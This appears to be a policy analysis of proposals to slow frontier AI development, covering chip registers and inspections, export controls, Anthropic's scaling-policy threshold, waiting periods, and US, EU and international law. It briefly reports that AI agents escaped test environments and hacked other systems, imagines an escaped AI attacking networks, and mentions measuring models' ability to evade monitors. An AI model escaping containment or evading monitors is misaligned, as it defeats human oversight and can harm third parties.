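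Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still support the proposal. They think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). But they expect a limit to delay this somewhat, and they think extending an existing standard would be easier than creating a complete one from scratch. They would also limit research into better pretraining, because otherwise companies would accumulate methods that they could use all at once when the limit rose, or that rivals could steal before then.

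Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add three other measures: capability after all training is finished, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders would have to test unreleased models. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Its internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so the 6.9-point gap is about two months of progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

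### Finding the chips

Evaluators cannot test a model they do not know about, so enforcing even a limit on capability depends on finding the chips that could train such a model. The small number of suppliers makes this easier. Besides ASML and TSMC, inspectors could watch SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all the high-speed memory that goes beside each processor. Other firms put the finished chips into servers and sell them to data centres.

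Inspectors could compare the records from different stages of chip production. An H100 uses five stacks of memory. If memory makers had delivered 5.5 million stacks for H100s, enough for 1.1 million chips, and the chip's maker declared only a million finished chips, up to 100,000 could be missing. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way. The method would work less well for chips made entirely in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the kind of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, though it had not yet produced working chips.

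| Check | What already exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Manufacturers' sales records | An international list of every chip's owner and location |
| Inspections | Evaluations that companies agree to, and EU powers to evaluate models | Inspectors who enforce limits on training |
| Power monitoring | Satellite images and electricity records | Reliably telling training from other work by its power use |
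| On-chip reporting | Optional location software from Nvidia | Tamper-proof records of what each chip has computed |
| Staff interviews | Voluntary ones, such as METR's at Anthropic | A duty to answer inspectors' questions |
| Whistleblowing | Legal protection for some employees, including in California | Protection and rewards under an international agreement |

With a register, inspectors would not have to visit every chip. If a fraction *f* of registered chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors examine *k* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one is

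1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the registered chips are involved in a violation, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are involved, about 3,000 checks are needed for the same chance. Chips missing from the register would never be sampled.

Electricity use can reveal large unlisted sites. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 26,000 of them need about 36 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. If methods became three times as efficient each year, 950 chips might do the same job after three years. They would need only 1.3 megawatts, which would not stand out at a factory or a university. Better methods therefore make secret projects both cheaper and harder to detect.

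Nvidia's location software estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, customers can choose not to run the software, and knowing a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing.

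*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check whether developers were complying with a limit on training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters it was working on, in a form that the owner could not alter. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat short sections of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Engineers would need to make this mechanism secure enough to resist tampering by a government that owned the chips. Replacing or modifying the tens of millions of chips already in use would take years.

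Employees may be the best source of information about work that leaves no visible trace, such as research into better methods. Suppose a secret project has 200 staff, each with an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 87%, but it falls to 18% if fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful in countries where reporting is reasonably safe. Elsewhere, monitoring devices are more useful because they don't depend on anyone taking that risk.

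### What export controls have achieved

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China, which is the closest thing to a real test of controlling compute. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these models, the H800, which it had bought legally before the United States banned its export to China a year after the first rules.

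Chinese companies also rented restricted chips in other countries, since the rules covered exports but not using a chip over the internet. The United States acted against this only on 19 November 2026, after the loophole had been open for four years. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Within days, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to four South-East Asian countries.

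The effect would probably be large. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If releases reflect research output, and labour and compute contribute equally to it, halving the pace would be equivalent to losing about three-quarters of the company's research compute. This is a rough inference from a forecast, and Moonshot may find substitutes, but it suggests that renting chips abroad had undone much of the effect of the earlier controls.

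Smugglers also get restricted chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that they took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers obtained at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips in three months of 2025. That July, Bloomberg found that companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts, though it could not establish how they would get them.

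Smuggled chips end up with many different owners, so they are less useful than the same number in one place. Even so, 140,000 is more than five times the 26,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Smuggling on this scale matters less if the aim is to keep China behind the United States, because American companies have far more chips. It would matter much more under a limit that applied to everyone, because the leading companies would no longer be advancing and a single project with 26,000 hidden chips might be able to catch up.

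Export controls have made chips scarcer for Chinese developers, but they have not slowed the most advanced AI development. American companies can buy the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China, so the controls may have helped them move faster. The controls also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that no foreign inspector could monitor. Enforcing a limit on all developers would rely on the same factories and sales records, but the Chinese government would help find hidden chips instead of helping its companies buy them. Washington would also have to inspect American data centres, which its export rules have never required.

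## Whether companies and governments would accept a limit

Inspectors could enter American data centres only if Congress passed a law or the companies let them in. So far, companies have promised more than governments have required. Anthropic's promises are among the most detailed, and in November 2026 it reached the point where the most important ones apply.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

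Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. It lists capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, including the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic can cross that threshold in two ways. One is to build models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

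1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

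Doubling the pace here means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would normally make in two. If effective compute normally grows *B*-fold in a year, then at *p* times the normal pace

growth in a year = B^p

In Anthropic's example, normal growth is ninefold, so a doubled pace means 81-fold growth. METR's main estimate put Anthropic at 1.9 times its old pace, which would give about 65-fold growth. That is just short of the threshold, by a gap well within METR's margin of error.

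Anthropic narrowed the definition in July. If AI tools double the pace of research but good ideas become twice as hard to find, overall progress stays constant, and Anthropic no longer counts this as crossing the threshold. This is because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a constant pace gives little reason to expect that. The change is reasonable, but it means AI could be doing a great deal of Anthropic's research before the company crosses the threshold.

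On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it concluded in a filing that the company had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

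Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the policy allows Anthropic to act on expectations. Acting on expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

### What Anthropic must do now

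Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. It has to pursue ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also has to keep records of all critical work on AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. In addition, it must test its models' goals systematically and find ways around its own safeguards before outsiders do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished building a system for finding these workarounds in October.

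The duty most useful to outsiders is independent review of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to at least one independent reviewer. The reviewer then publishes an assessment, and Anthropic cannot suppress criticism except to protect confidential details.

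Anthropic's earlier policies were stricter. The company had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay development in only two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|
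| It has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |

Neither situation clearly exists today. OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to be confident of a long lead, and no company has shown that it has contained the risk. Both promises also depend on strong evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which is hard to get. If every company adopted the same terms, they could all continue development while each waited for proof from the others.

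Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but the company would decide whether to do so. Its board can also change the policy, and approved five versions between February and July.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set a higher threshold and a stricter response. If AI made progress five times as fast for several months, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since given GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest risk rating, "Critical", for hacking, but still released both. Like any company that writes its own rules, OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

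### Holding back a model and holding back research

Companies have been more willing to delay a release than to delay research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with extra safeguards. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

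Neither decision stopped Anthropic from using its best models to build better ones. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slowing that work too, because he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced some first steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic will also delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

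Amodei wants a law with a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. The AI Futures Project had proposed the same kind of rule in July, but with a nine-month wait.

A waiting period slows research by forcing companies to use older AI. If AI's usefulness for research doubles every *D* days, then after a wait of *W* days researchers have tools that are only

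2^(−W/D)

times as useful as the newest ones. On TasteVal, the test of how well models choose experiments, efficiency has recently doubled about every three months. At that rate, a 14-day wait leaves researchers with tools 90% as good as the newest. A 60-day wait leaves them with 63% and a 90-day wait with 50%.

The effect on dates is smaller than those percentages suggest, because AI is only one input to research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delays with the AI Futures Model.

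| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians have a wide range around them. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. TED-AI arrives later than the wait alone would suggest because each generation of models gets less help from the one before. Lifland's model put the effect of the six-week delay to pretraining at only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

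Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost absurd. He had compared Amodei's September essay to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland is less critical because Anthropic will at least get practice applying a waiting period.

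Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. This could mean that markets will tolerate some restraint, but a delay of a few weeks is probably too small to test this. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had described using AI to build better AI as central to its business in its prospectus, and had warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

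Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes developers can make the risks very small by building AI carefully. Lifland, who favours a halt, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, which a waiting period will not resolve.

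### What American law might allow

President Trump opposes slowing AI development, but he has asked companies to police themselves. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine). Even with legal force, audits would slow a company only if somebody could act on a bad result.

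Members of Congress have proposed giving the government that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared three of the proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further.

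| Proposal | Main sponsor | What the government could do to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Block a dangerous model, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Refuse to approve the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Limit how fast capabilities grow, and put its own evaluators inside companies |
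| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar | Pause advanced development and outlaw superintelligence |

Only the SAFE AI Act and the Sanders–Casar ban would directly control how fast companies improve their models. Under the MONITOR Act, a company might wait months for permission to sell a model while using it for research. The wait could still slow development, since a company that cannot sell its newest model has less money for chips.

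The ban would also cover systems with the "precursor" traits listed in the bill. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that this would criminalise AI that people already use. A broad list makes it harder for companies to approach superintelligence while denying that they have built it, but also creates more opponents. Casar now calls a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

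Amodei's proposals are stronger than the voluntary accord. He wants mandatory testing, independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and a government able to block internal training as well as releases. He also wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed. However, a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have overridden a good deal of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no law. By December, he strongly agreed with Amodei's new position on state law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

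The midterm elections improved the prospects for all these bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI had decided few races. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, which would almost certainly require many Republican votes. He might accept a law on testing or protecting children more readily than one that limits capabilities, since he objects that slowing down would give China an advantage.

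Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, it might take effect too late, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it was signed. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher would probably have existed for a year or more by then. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, more than a decade after the measures would start.

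### What the European Union can order

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

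At September's rate, Anthropic would earn about $65 billion a year. A fine of 3% of that would be just under $2 billion, about a fifth of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A company that expected to win the race to superintelligence might pay the fine, so losing the European market is the more serious threat.

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including assessing and reducing serious risks and reporting incidents, but it does not limit how fast anyone may improve a model. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption would matter most if a company built a superhuman AI researcher and kept it for its own use.

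Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may show how far the Commission's powers extend, because some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over dangerous experiments, even though it can act against dangerous products.

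### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI several times, but much of what officials say they agreed is not in any joint text.

| When | What they agreed | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | A White House announcement |
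| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the meeting |
| November 2026 | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

Bessent's claim did not appear in any written statement released after the November talks in Shenzhen, according to Voice of America. He may have described the conversation accurately, but neither government could hold the other to what was said. "Joint guardrails" could mean anything from a shared list of forbidden uses to limits on training.

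The incident channel is the most practical result. If an AI system escaped and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered the attack. The channel might also give officials experience in sharing sensitive information, which they would need for inspections. But it does not require either government to restrain its developers.

When the heads of several American companies called for a slowdown in September, China described it as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). China's suspicion is easy to understand, since Amodei wants to coordinate with it on safety while keeping the American export controls that deny it chips. A limit that applied equally to both countries would be easier to defend in Beijing but harder in Washington.

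### Declarations and appeals

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore keep their promises without delaying any model.

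Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His appeal is not binding, and a year would be very fast for the United Nations. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing, at a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November, to start drafting rules for them, and they have not decided whether those rules will be binding.

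### What researchers and the public want

Many people who build frontier AI want governments to prepare for a slowdown. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic. The signatories asked only for the means to slow development, so any of them could still oppose a particular limit.

AI researchers more broadly seem to agree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That total combines people who might accept a two-month waiting period with people who want a halt, so it does not show majority support for either. Researchers' answers also depend heavily on wording, as AI Impacts' 2023 survey showed.

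The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the Democratic former national security adviser Susan Rice. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, it has no time limit and covers only superintelligence. It does not specify who would judge whether a consensus existed, or how to tell when an ordinary model was becoming too capable.

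Most Americans would prefer AI to develop more slowly. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, which is the main reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

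A September CBS News poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to the full headline of the network's *Will AI harm humans?* This view is closer to support for pacing than for a ban on superintelligence, although people who want AI development to continue could still object to building a system that outperforms everyone.

These polls don't measure how much people would give up to get what they prefer. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may worry mainly about jobs, and might oppose a limit that made their retirement savings fall. Politicians have more reason to act if concern about AI changes how people vote, and in November it seems to have done so only in some local races and ballot measures. But the concern crosses party lines, and few Americans think one party handles AI better than the other. A Republican who supported a limit would therefore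 take less political risk than on most issues that divide Congress.

### Who has accepted a binding duty

A duty is binding if somebody else can punish a company for breaking it. The European Union and California have both imposed such duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at $65 billion a year.

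Anthropic could probably break its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* without breaking the California law, SB 53, because it keeps a separate framework for complying with that law. Securities law gives outsiders a little more power. Investors can sue if the company's prospectus misled them about whether it had crossed the threshold, but not because it went on developing AI too fast.

The US government has restricted companies that supply chips to China, but it has not limited how fast American developers can improve their models. China has not accepted an international limit either. The 14-day waiting period is unusual because it should delay research at a leading company, if only slightly. Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it at any time.

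Company leaders have still become much more open to limits in a year. Amodei dismissed a substantial slowdown in January 2026, but by November he was asking for a law that would let the government block his own company's training runs. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared limits, including one based on perplexity. Their support makes a law easier to pass because the industry is no longer united against one. Congress can test that support by writing a bill with a specific limit, a date and a penalty, and seeing whether the companies' lobbyists support it.
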